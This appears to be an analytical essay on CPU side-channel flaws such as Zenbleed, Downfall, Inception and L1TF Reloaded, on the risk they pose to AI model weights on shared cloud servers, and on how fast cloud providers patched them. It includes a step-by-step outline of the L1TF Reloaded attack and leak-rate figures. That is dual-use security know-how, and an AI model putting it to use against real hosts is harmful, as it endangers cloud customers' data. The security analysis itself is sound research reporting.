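A customer who rents a whole server still shares it with the provider's hypervisor, so a malicious customer could try to steal the provider's credentials from the host. Nobody demonstrated such a theft using the three flaws in 2023, although Linux and Xen developers warned that data could leak from a host to its guests.

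Many AI machines are much smaller than a full server. AWS's bare-metal version of G4dn has 48 cores and eight T4 GPUs, while the smallest G4dn has two cores and one GPU, so up to eight customers could share a server. Google's smallest A2 has one A100 GPU and 12 virtual processors, an eighth of what the eight-GPU version has.

Customers may share a server without sharing a core. AWS gives most virtual machines whole cores, which helps more against Zenbleed and Downfall than against Inception. Google says each virtual processor is one thread of a core, but this doesn't settle whether two customers could each get a thread of the same core.

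### Ordinary servers with valuable credentials

A company that trains models also needs many ordinary servers to schedule training jobs, store code, check employees' logins and keep the credentials for its other systems. This work rarely needs a whole machine, so these servers are more likely than the GPU machines to share hardware with other customers.

An attacker could steal a token from one of these servers and use it to get to the weights, even if the company's GPU machines had Sapphire Rapids processors and were not shared with other customers.

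Zenbleed and Downfall are hard to exploit in the cloud because the attacker has to run a program on the same core as something valuable, and customers normally can't choose which other customers share their hardware. Renting many small machines improves the odds, but it costs money and may attract the provider's attention. The danger was greatest with providers that let customers share cores.

### Untrusted programs inside one machine

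A customer who has a server to themselves is still exposed if the attacker's program is already running on it. Ormandy says Zenbleed works across containers and sandboxes, which are meant to isolate programs the owner doesn't trust.

AI companies have several reasons to run such programs:

- Research teams or outside clients may share one GPU server, each with its own containers.
- A chatbot may run code for its users, including code that the model itself has written.
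- Programmers install free software packages from the internet, and one of these may contain hidden malicious code.

In each case, even if the company had denied the program access to its keys, the program could collect them from other programs on the same core of an unpatched Rome server. I think this is a more realistic threat to an AI company than a hostile customer on the same server, because the attacker doesn't need to find the right server.

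Workloads that run on separate parts of one GPU still share the host processor. On its newer G4 machines, Google lets customers split a GPU into as many as four parts within a single virtual machine. Google warns that this doesn't securely separate tenants, because all the parts belong to the same virtual machine.

The owner of a DGX A100 had to deal with the three flaws without a cloud provider's help. A university that gave hundreds of students access to the machine had good reason to install the fixes at once, but a company that let only its own trusted staff and software use it had little to fear.

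### AI servers today

Cloud providers still offer many of the 2023 machine types, but the newest AI servers mostly use other processors. The table shows which flaws made public in 2025 and 2026 affect them, but it isn't a complete list.

| Host processor | AI servers | Flaws of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Rome | DGX A100, Azure ND A100 v4, AWS G5 | Safe-return weakness |
| AMD Milan | AWS P5, P5e, G6 and Inf2 | Transient Scheduler Attacks, safe-return weakness |
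| AMD Turin | Google G4 | Three flaws announced in November 2026 |
| Intel Cascade Lake | AWS P4d, Google A2 and G2 | Missing from Intel's current list |
| Intel Ice Lake | AWS Trn1 | CVE-2024-45332, Indirect Target Selection |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids | AWS P5en and Trn2, Google A3 with H100 | CVE-2024-45332 |
| Intel Emerald Rapids | AWS P6-B200 and P6-B300, Google A4 and A3 Ultra | CVE-2024-45332 |
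| Intel Granite Rapids | AWS G7 | Neither of the two Intel flaws above |
| Nvidia Grace | AWS P6e-GB200, Google A4X and A4X Max | Unclear |

Google also has a newer series called A5X, which Google Cloud lists among its GPU machines. Its host processor is not yet confirmed.

The Intel entries come from Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. CVE-2024-45332 involves delayed updates to the processor's branch predictions and is fixed with new microcode. It affects Sapphire Rapids, which had none of the three 2023 flaws. Indirect Target Selection also involves branch prediction. Intel says that a guest can't use it against the host on Ice Lake, but the chip still needs microcode and software updates for other forms of the attack.

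Cascade Lake's absence from Intel's public list is worrying because AWS and Google still rent out A100 machines with these processors. Intel says it may leave out processors whose servicing period has ended, and may not check them for new flaws. It offers longer servicing for some chips to customers who have an agreement with it, so AWS and Google may still receive fixes that the public list doesn't show.

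For Rome and Milan servers, the main recent problem is a weakness in Linux's safe-return protection against Inception. Researchers tested it on a Ryzen 7 4700G, a desktop chip with the same Zen 2 design as Rome, according to 凤凰网's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026). They found the kernel's location in all ten attempts, in a median of 548 seconds. At the measured rate of 5.47 bytes per second, leaking a 32-byte key would take about six seconds, and leaking a terabyte of model weights would take almost 5,800 years.

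The same researchers also got around eIBRS, an Intel defence against planted branch predictions. Bada (2026) reported in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that AMD issued a fix, while Intel preferred to pay a bounty.

Google's G4 machines use AMD's newer Turin processors. In November 2026, Google warned that three flaws in these chips could leak data between processes (The Hacker News, *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data*, 2026). The risk is within a single virtual machine, so it matters most to customers who run untrusted programs alongside valuable ones.

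Some customers use confidential virtual machines to hide their weights and prompts from the provider as well. Two attacks published in November 2026 break that protection on AMD processors. With *SKYFALL*, whoever controls the host can read data from a confidential guest.

The attack exploits a shortcut for finding data in the level 1 cache. The processor computes a short code from the data's address and uses it to guess where the data is. Two addresses can have the same code, so the attacker picks one whose code matches that of the protected data, and the processor briefly supplies the protected data by mistake. The attack builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks of 2025 and gets past some of the fixes for them.

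The other attack, Mior, also lets a malicious host change the guest's memory and forge the reports customers use to check that a confidential machine is genuine, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Google offers a confidential version of one G4 size, but it is unclear whether either attack works on it.

Nvidia's Grace processors have Arm cores, so the AMD and Intel flaws don't directly apply to them. But Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that a new form of Spectre, called Branch Target Reuse, works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets just-in-time compilers, which turn a program into machine code while it is running. Browsers, programming languages and operating-system kernels use them. It is not yet clear whether the attack works on Grace.

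AWS's Grace and Granite Rapids machines, which are among the newest, have one thread per core, so two programs can't run on the same core at the same time and leak data to each other. Programs can still take turns on a core, though, and some flaws, including Zenbleed, also leak data that way.

Google sells A4X Max only as a bare-metal server, so customers don't share a machine with one another, but they will have to do more of the repairs themselves when the next flaw appears.

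## What the published dates show about patching speed

The longer a host went without a fix, the more danger the flaws posed to its servers. Google said on the day of Ormandy's announcement that it had already fixed Zenbleed, and cloudscale.ch finished patching about seven and a half hours after Xen's advisory. Google had received working microcode two months before the announcement, so it may have taken much longer than cloudscale.ch to install it.

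### Four dates that matter

- The report date is the day the finder tells the chip maker about the flaw.
- The fix date is the day a provider receives a usable fix.
- The disclosure date is the day the flaw becomes public.
- The completion date is the day the provider repairs its last affected host.

The two measures of speed follow from these dates:

- Deployment time = completion date − fix date
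- Exposure window = completion date − disclosure date, or zero if the provider finished before disclosure

If a provider receives the fix on the day of disclosure, its deployment time equals its exposure window. Neither calculation uses the date the flaw was reported, because providers can't install a fix before it exists.

Disclosure dates are easy to find, and a few providers publish completion dates. Providers almost never publish fix dates, but Google's fix date for Zenbleed is known because its researchers published a timeline.

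### Zenbleed: a few days or two months

According to the timeline Peter_Brosdahl copied, Google received beta microcode for Rome servers on 23 May 2023, 62 days before the disclosure on 24 July.

Google's deployment time was therefore between less than a day and 62 days. Google may have started with a few hosts in May and updated the rest over two months, or it may have waited for the finished microcode and updated everything in a few days in July. Its deployment time would be about two months in either case, because the measure includes time spent waiting.

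The beta version's release may also be the wrong date to count from, since a careful provider might not install a beta on hosts that customers use. The table shows how much time a provider had before disclosure under different assumptions.

| When the provider first had a usable fix | Days before disclosure |
|---|---|
| 23 May, when Google received the beta microcode | 62 |
| 30 May, when AMD said it had sent partners its security notice | 55 |
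| 6 June, the date of the server microcode in AMD's bulletin | 48 |
| 20 July, when AMD published its patches | 4 |

AWS had installed the microcode on all its affected machines by 28 July, but the date it received the microcode is unknown. Deployment took at most 59 days if AWS received the microcode with AMD's notice on 30 May, or at most eight days if it first received it on 20 July.

AWS's exposure window of up to four days is also a poor measure of how fast it could patch. Wiz thought the early disclosure had disrupted the providers' plans. If the agreed date was 8 August, as Xen said, AWS finished 11 days before it and would have had no exposure window under the original plan.

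AWS's notice contains the only completion date for a GPU machine in the 2023 record. The G5 family, which many customers use for AI, was patched by the same date as the ordinary C5a family. GPU hosts are usually harder to update, but this microcode works when loaded on a running host, which may explain why G5 wasn't finished later. AWS didn't say how it installed the update.

The fastest rollout is also hard to measure. Engineers at cloudscale.ch chose the microcode at around 22:00 and finished installing it at 01:33, about three and a half hours later. But AMD had published its patches four days earlier. Measured from then, the rollout took more than four days, and for nearly all of that time the engineers did not know they needed the update.

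### Downfall: why 349 days is the wrong number

Downfall became public 349 days after it was reported to Intel. The comparable figure for Zenbleed is 70 days, counted from Google's report on 15 May. Google's 62 days are not comparable because they are counted from a fix.

Nobody has published when any provider received the Downfall microcode. The early work on Xen and Linux doesn't establish when they got it, because those developers could have relied on a description of how the fix would behave. Providers may have had the microcode for most of a year or for only a few weeks.

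### How long hosts stayed exposed

Exposure windows are easier to estimate because the disclosure date is known. In the table, Zenbleed's window starts with Xen's advisory at 16:00 UTC on 24 July.

| Provider | Flaw | Exposure window of the last host |
|---|---|---|
| Google Compute Engine | All three | None |
| AWS | Downfall and Inception | None |
| cloudscale.ch | Zenbleed | About 7.5 hours |
| UpCloud | Zenbleed | Up to 8 hours |
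| OVHcloud Public Cloud | Downfall | Up to 3 days |
| AWS | Zenbleed | Up to 4 days |
| Azure, except customers who had suspended updates | Downfall | Up to 6 days |
| Google Distributed Cloud | Downfall | Up to 301 days |
| OVHcloud VMware hosts | Downfall | At least 267 days |

Each "none" is based on the provider's own statements, and AWS's statements on Downfall and Inception were vague. If AWS was still testing the Zenbleed microcode around 26 July, as Wiz's note seems to show, its window was at least two days.

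Most of the known windows lasted less than a week. Two may have lasted most of a year, both for products where the provider depended on another company.

### Why some hosts waited longer

Dependence on suppliers is the best-supported explanation for slower patching, because it also accounts for delays within a single company. Google fixed Compute Engine before the products that relied on partners, and OVHcloud fixed its Public Cloud before its VMware hosts. Differences in skill or openness between companies can't explain those delays.

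The pattern continued with Reptar, another processor flaw, which Intel disclosed in November 2023. Google Cloud had fixed its main servers by then but needed an update from the manufacturer for Distributed Cloud Edge. In July 2026, it was still applying patches from VMware's owner, Broadcom, to VMware Engine. That month it was also installing live patches worldwide, without restarts, for a flaw in its own hypervisor.

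Other organisations had the same difficulty. GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, installed the Zenbleed microcode on all the Zen 2 machines in its research clusters while still waiting for an official update from VMware. Lower urgency may explain part of the gap at Google, though, because each VMware Engine server has only one customer.

Early notice clearly matters, but a provider doesn't have to find the flaw itself to get it. Venables reports in *Google researchers discover 'Reptar,’ a new CPU vulnerability* that Google's researchers found Reptar too, but Google also had its main servers ready for Inception, which others had found, on the day it was disclosed. It probably helped that Google belongs to the group that chip makers tell in advance. The quick repairs at cloudscale.ch and UpCloud show that a provider can do without early notice if the fix is simple, though it remains exposed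 for several hours.

The need for restarts should also affect patching speed, but the 2023 dates can't show how much. Inception is the best test because fixing it usually required a change to the hypervisor. Oderland's *Information about the “Inception” and “Downfall” vulnerabilities* reports that the web host had patched its affected servers, but no provider is known to have published the date it finished installing the Inception fix.

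The effect of processor mix is just as hard to isolate. A cloud with 50 affected hosts can finish patching sooner than one with 50,000, but none of the providers said how many it had. Of the three fixes, Downfall's slowed some programs the most, but no provider said that this delayed the fix. GoDaddy installed it within hours and noticed almost no slowdown.

Some apparent differences in speed are really differences in what companies publish. Google can be very exact about when it repaired flaws in its own software. On 31 August 2026, according to the Google Cloud bulletin feed, Google repaired a fault that had exposed customers' disks. It announced the fault on 26 October, so anyone who took the date of the notice as the date of the repair would have been wrong by 56 days.

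Google gave even more exact times for a fault in Vertex AI, its service for running AI models, which sent some customers' answers to other customers in September 2025. It later published the time of each repair to the minute, with one time for Anthropic's models and another for open models such as DeepSeek's. Google has never published repair times like these for Zenbleed, Downfall or Inception. It could have given the date it patched the last host, even though a fix that spreads across a whole fleet has no single moment of repair.

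### What the silent providers could change

The known exposure windows probably make the industry look faster at patching than it was, because a company that patches in one night has a reason to write about it. The size of this bias is unknown but limited.

Google, AWS, cloudscale.ch, UpCloud and Oderland published enough to show that they finished patching Zenbleed within a week. No completion date is known for Azure, Cloudflare, Akamai, DigitalOcean or Vultr, so the share of these ten providers that finished within a week could be anywhere from half to all.

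The range widens when we include Oracle, Hetzner, IBM Cloud, Fly.io, CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, whose notices nobody has searched for this comparison. If all 17 providers had affected hosts, between 29 and 100 per cent of them finished patching within a week. The lower figure is very pessimistic because it counts every provider without a known date as taking longer than a week. Akamai, for example, said that it had fixed its hosts but didn't give a date. Still, with a range this wide, an average of the published times would be misleading, especially for GPU clouds, for which there is no figure.

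### L1TF Reloaded: a fix from 2018 that didn't hold

Completion dates are useful only if the fix works. In 2025, researchers in Amsterdam and Birmingham stole data on a Google host through L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), an Intel flaw that cloud providers had dealt with in 2018. They described the attack, L1TF Reloaded, in a private report to the providers and later in the paper *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues).

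A guest keeps a table that translates its addresses into memory locations, and it can mark an entry as invalid. When the guest uses an invalid entry, a processor with L1TF stops the translation but still checks the level 1 cache for the entry's memory location and briefly passes on any data there. A guest can therefore read any of the host's memory that is in its core's level 1 cache.

Complete protection requires either a newer processor or turning off the hardware that translates guests' addresses, which makes virtual machines very slow. Providers chose protection that slows machines less, in which their hypervisors empty the cache before a guest runs and keep different customers off the same core. This leaves one gap, because the hypervisor can run on one thread of a core while the guest runs on the other. Closing it would also have slowed machines a lot, and Linux developers doubted that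 anyone could exploit it. Concern about slowdown affected which fix the providers installed, whether or not it affected how quickly they installed it.

The attack uses that gap:

1. The attacker rents a virtual machine with both threads of one core.
2. On the first thread, the attacker asks the hypervisor for a service and supplies a position far outside a list. As in the Spectre example, the processor guesses that the position is valid and fetches data from the place the attacker chose.
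3. The processor discards this work. The code never uses the data in a way that reveals them, so Linux developers had considered such code harmless. But the data are now in the cache.
4. On the second thread, the attacker reads them through L1TF before the hypervisor empties the cache.

The researchers tested this on Google's N1 machines and Amazon's C5 machines, with permission from both companies. They rented whole hosts and attacked only their own virtual machines to avoid touching other customers' data. The companies confirmed that these hosts had the same hardware and software as shared ones, and gave the researchers no inside information.

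In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) describe how they examined cloud hosts from inside a guest. They identified the processor by measuring how much branch history it stored, because a hypervisor can misreport the model. They also timed the cache before and after the hypervisor ran to find out whether the hypervisor was emptying it. Experts can therefore check a provider's statement about its hosts from outside, but ordinary customers can't do so reliably.

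The attack leaked about one byte per second. On the Google host, the researchers found another virtual machine, listed its programs and stole its web server's private key, which took 15 hours on average while other programs were running. On AWS, the same method revealed which virtual machines were on the host but no data from inside them. Amazon's hypervisor leaves guests' memory out of its own memory map, so the processor couldn't fetch it in step 2.

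This is much better evidence for the value of hypervisor design than AWS's claim about Nitro and Zenbleed, which nobody outside the company tested. But the researchers found that some records about other guests were still accessible on AWS, and CyberScoop reported that Amazon had sponsored part of the work.

The researchers' report to the two companies is dated 7 May 2025. Google published its notice 96 days later, on 11 August, and said it had already protected its servers. Both companies installed a patch that removes the exploitable code, and Google added a broader defence that limits what its hypervisor can reach. SecurityWeek reported that Google also paid the researchers $151,515, its highest cloud security reward.

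Google's exposure window for L1TF Reloaded was zero by the usual definition, but some of its older Intel hosts had been open to the attack while Google, like everyone else, considered L1TF fixed. The faulty Xen protection against Inception is a similar case.

### VMScape and later flaws

Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* reports that researchers told AMD and Intel on 7 June 2025 about VMScape, an attack that reads a host's memory from a guest. Google announced on 11 September that it had fixed its hosts without disrupting customers.

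Clouds that rely on a Linux distribution for patches waited longer. EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk VMSCAPE virtualization escape vulnerability* (2025), an advisory for European research computing centres, told clouds to update as soon as their distribution had a patch. On 25 November, 75 days after Google's notice, it first noted that most distributions had one. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), a reader learned of VMScape only through Ubuntu's security notice in mid-November, two months after the disclosure. There was a similar delay in 2023, when Ubuntu users waited 36 days for a kernel with the Zenbleed fix.

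Google puts its notices on one page, so it is the easiest large provider to follow over time. The table shows how far Google had got in addressing eight sets of processor flaws disclosed after the summer of 2023, along with L1TF Reloaded.

| Flaw | Google's notice | Google's main hosts | What customers still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reptar | 14 November 2023 | Fixed | Nothing |
| Indirect Target Selection | 12 May 2025 | Fixed, with further updates to follow | Nothing |
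| CVE-2024-45332 | 13 May 2025 | Fixed | Nothing |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks | 8 July 2025 | Fixed against leaks between guests | Stop and start the virtual machine |
| L1TF Reloaded | 11 August 2025 | Fixed | Nothing |
| CVE-2025-21090 and CVE-2025-22840 | 12 August 2025 | Waiting for planned maintenance | Nothing |
| VMScape | 11 September 2025 | Fixed | Nothing |
| CVE-2025-54518 in Zen 2 | 12 May 2026 | Fixed | Not stated |
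| Transient Scheduler Attacks in Zen 5 | By 12 November 2026 | Fixed against leaks between guests and from the host | Install a new kernel, then stop and start |

The exception in August 2025 affected AI servers. CVE-2025-21090 lets an ordinary program crash the host by combining two kinds of instruction for bulk arithmetic. Google listed the A3, A3 Ultra and A4 series, which have GPUs, among the affected machines. CVE-2025-22840, which can expose memory, affected only two series of ordinary machines. Google rated both flaws as medium severity and gave no completion date for the fix, so its GPU hosts may have gone without it for weeks.

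Patching the host is no longer enough to protect against the Transient Scheduler Attacks. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) says that the microcode has to work together with updates to the hypervisor and the operating system. Google had applied its own fixes by 8 July 2025, but data could still leak between programs inside a guest until the customer fully stopped the virtual machine and started it again, because an ordinary reboot doesn't turn on the protection. A company in the middle of a long training run has to either interrupt it or leave the virtual machine exposed.

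AMD had said that its Zen 5 chips didn't have these two flaws, but corrected this in November 2026, when it also disclosed a third flaw. The Hacker News reported that Google's customers on these chips, including those with G4 machines, had to wait for Google to update the processor information shown to their virtual machines, and also had to install a patched kernel and stop and start the machines. Google didn't explain how customers could tell when it had made the update. Debian's stable release had no fixed kernel on 12 November, so customers who used it couldn't yet apply the fix.

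### Could AI shorten the attacker's work?

An exposure window is dangerous only if someone can build an attack before it closes. Ormandy published a working attack program with the Zenbleed announcement, so attackers had one immediately, and AI could not have sped this up.

Moghimi, who discovered Downfall, needed two weeks to write an attack that stole encryption keys. OVHcloud's Public Cloud and most of Azure had the fix within six days. If an AI system could do the same work in a day, an attacker could have been ready while some of those hosts were still exposed. AI would have made little difference for VMware hosts that waited nine months for the fix, because a skilled human had plenty of time to write an attack.

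AI might also speed up some of the work in L1TF Reloaded. The researchers read through the hypervisor's source code by hand to find a few suitable lines, and had to work out how the companies' unpublished versions differed from ordinary Linux. Current AI systems are good at reading large amounts of code. But AI can't make the processor leak faster than the flaw allows, and the attacker still needs to be on the same host as the victim.

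AI could also help attackers before a flaw is announced. AMD's Zenbleed patches were public for four days before Ormandy explained them. The new Zen 5 microcode was available to Linux users from 23 September 2026, about seven weeks before Google's notice. An attacker who can quickly work out what an unexplained update repairs could exploit the flaw during such a gap. Long embargoes like Downfall's also become riskier if AI makes other people more likely to find the same flaw.

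There is strong evidence that AI finds many more software flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. It is unclear whether anyone has yet used AI to find a processor flaw like Zenbleed or to write an attack on one. Researchers were already finding more processor flaws in 2023, when Venables expected the trend to intensify.

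VulnCheck also found that attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. Any single flaw is therefore unlikely to be used, but if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers use twice as many, or about 1,400 out of 100,000.

The share is probably lower for processor flaws. None of the three Zen 5 flaws was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws on 12 November 2026, and Google said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the two Intel flaws of May 2025. Attackers also have easier options. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers used a mistake in the hypervisor to read 127 GB of a DigitalOcean host's memory from a guest. Reading that much with Inception would take more than 30 years at the 126 bytes per second it leaked on a Zen 2 server.

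In August 2026, researchers used a Spectre attack to steal a login token from another program on Cloudflare's Workers service, which runs many customers' code side by side. The attack leaked at most 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026). That is still fast enough to steal a 500-byte token in about five and a half minutes. Cloudflare says it has stopped the attack.

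The lack of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Amsterdam researchers ran versions of L1TF Reloaded on Google's and Amazon's hosts for weeks, and neither company's monitoring detected them. VulnCheck would probably not have counted a criminal attack using the same method in its 1.4 per cent.
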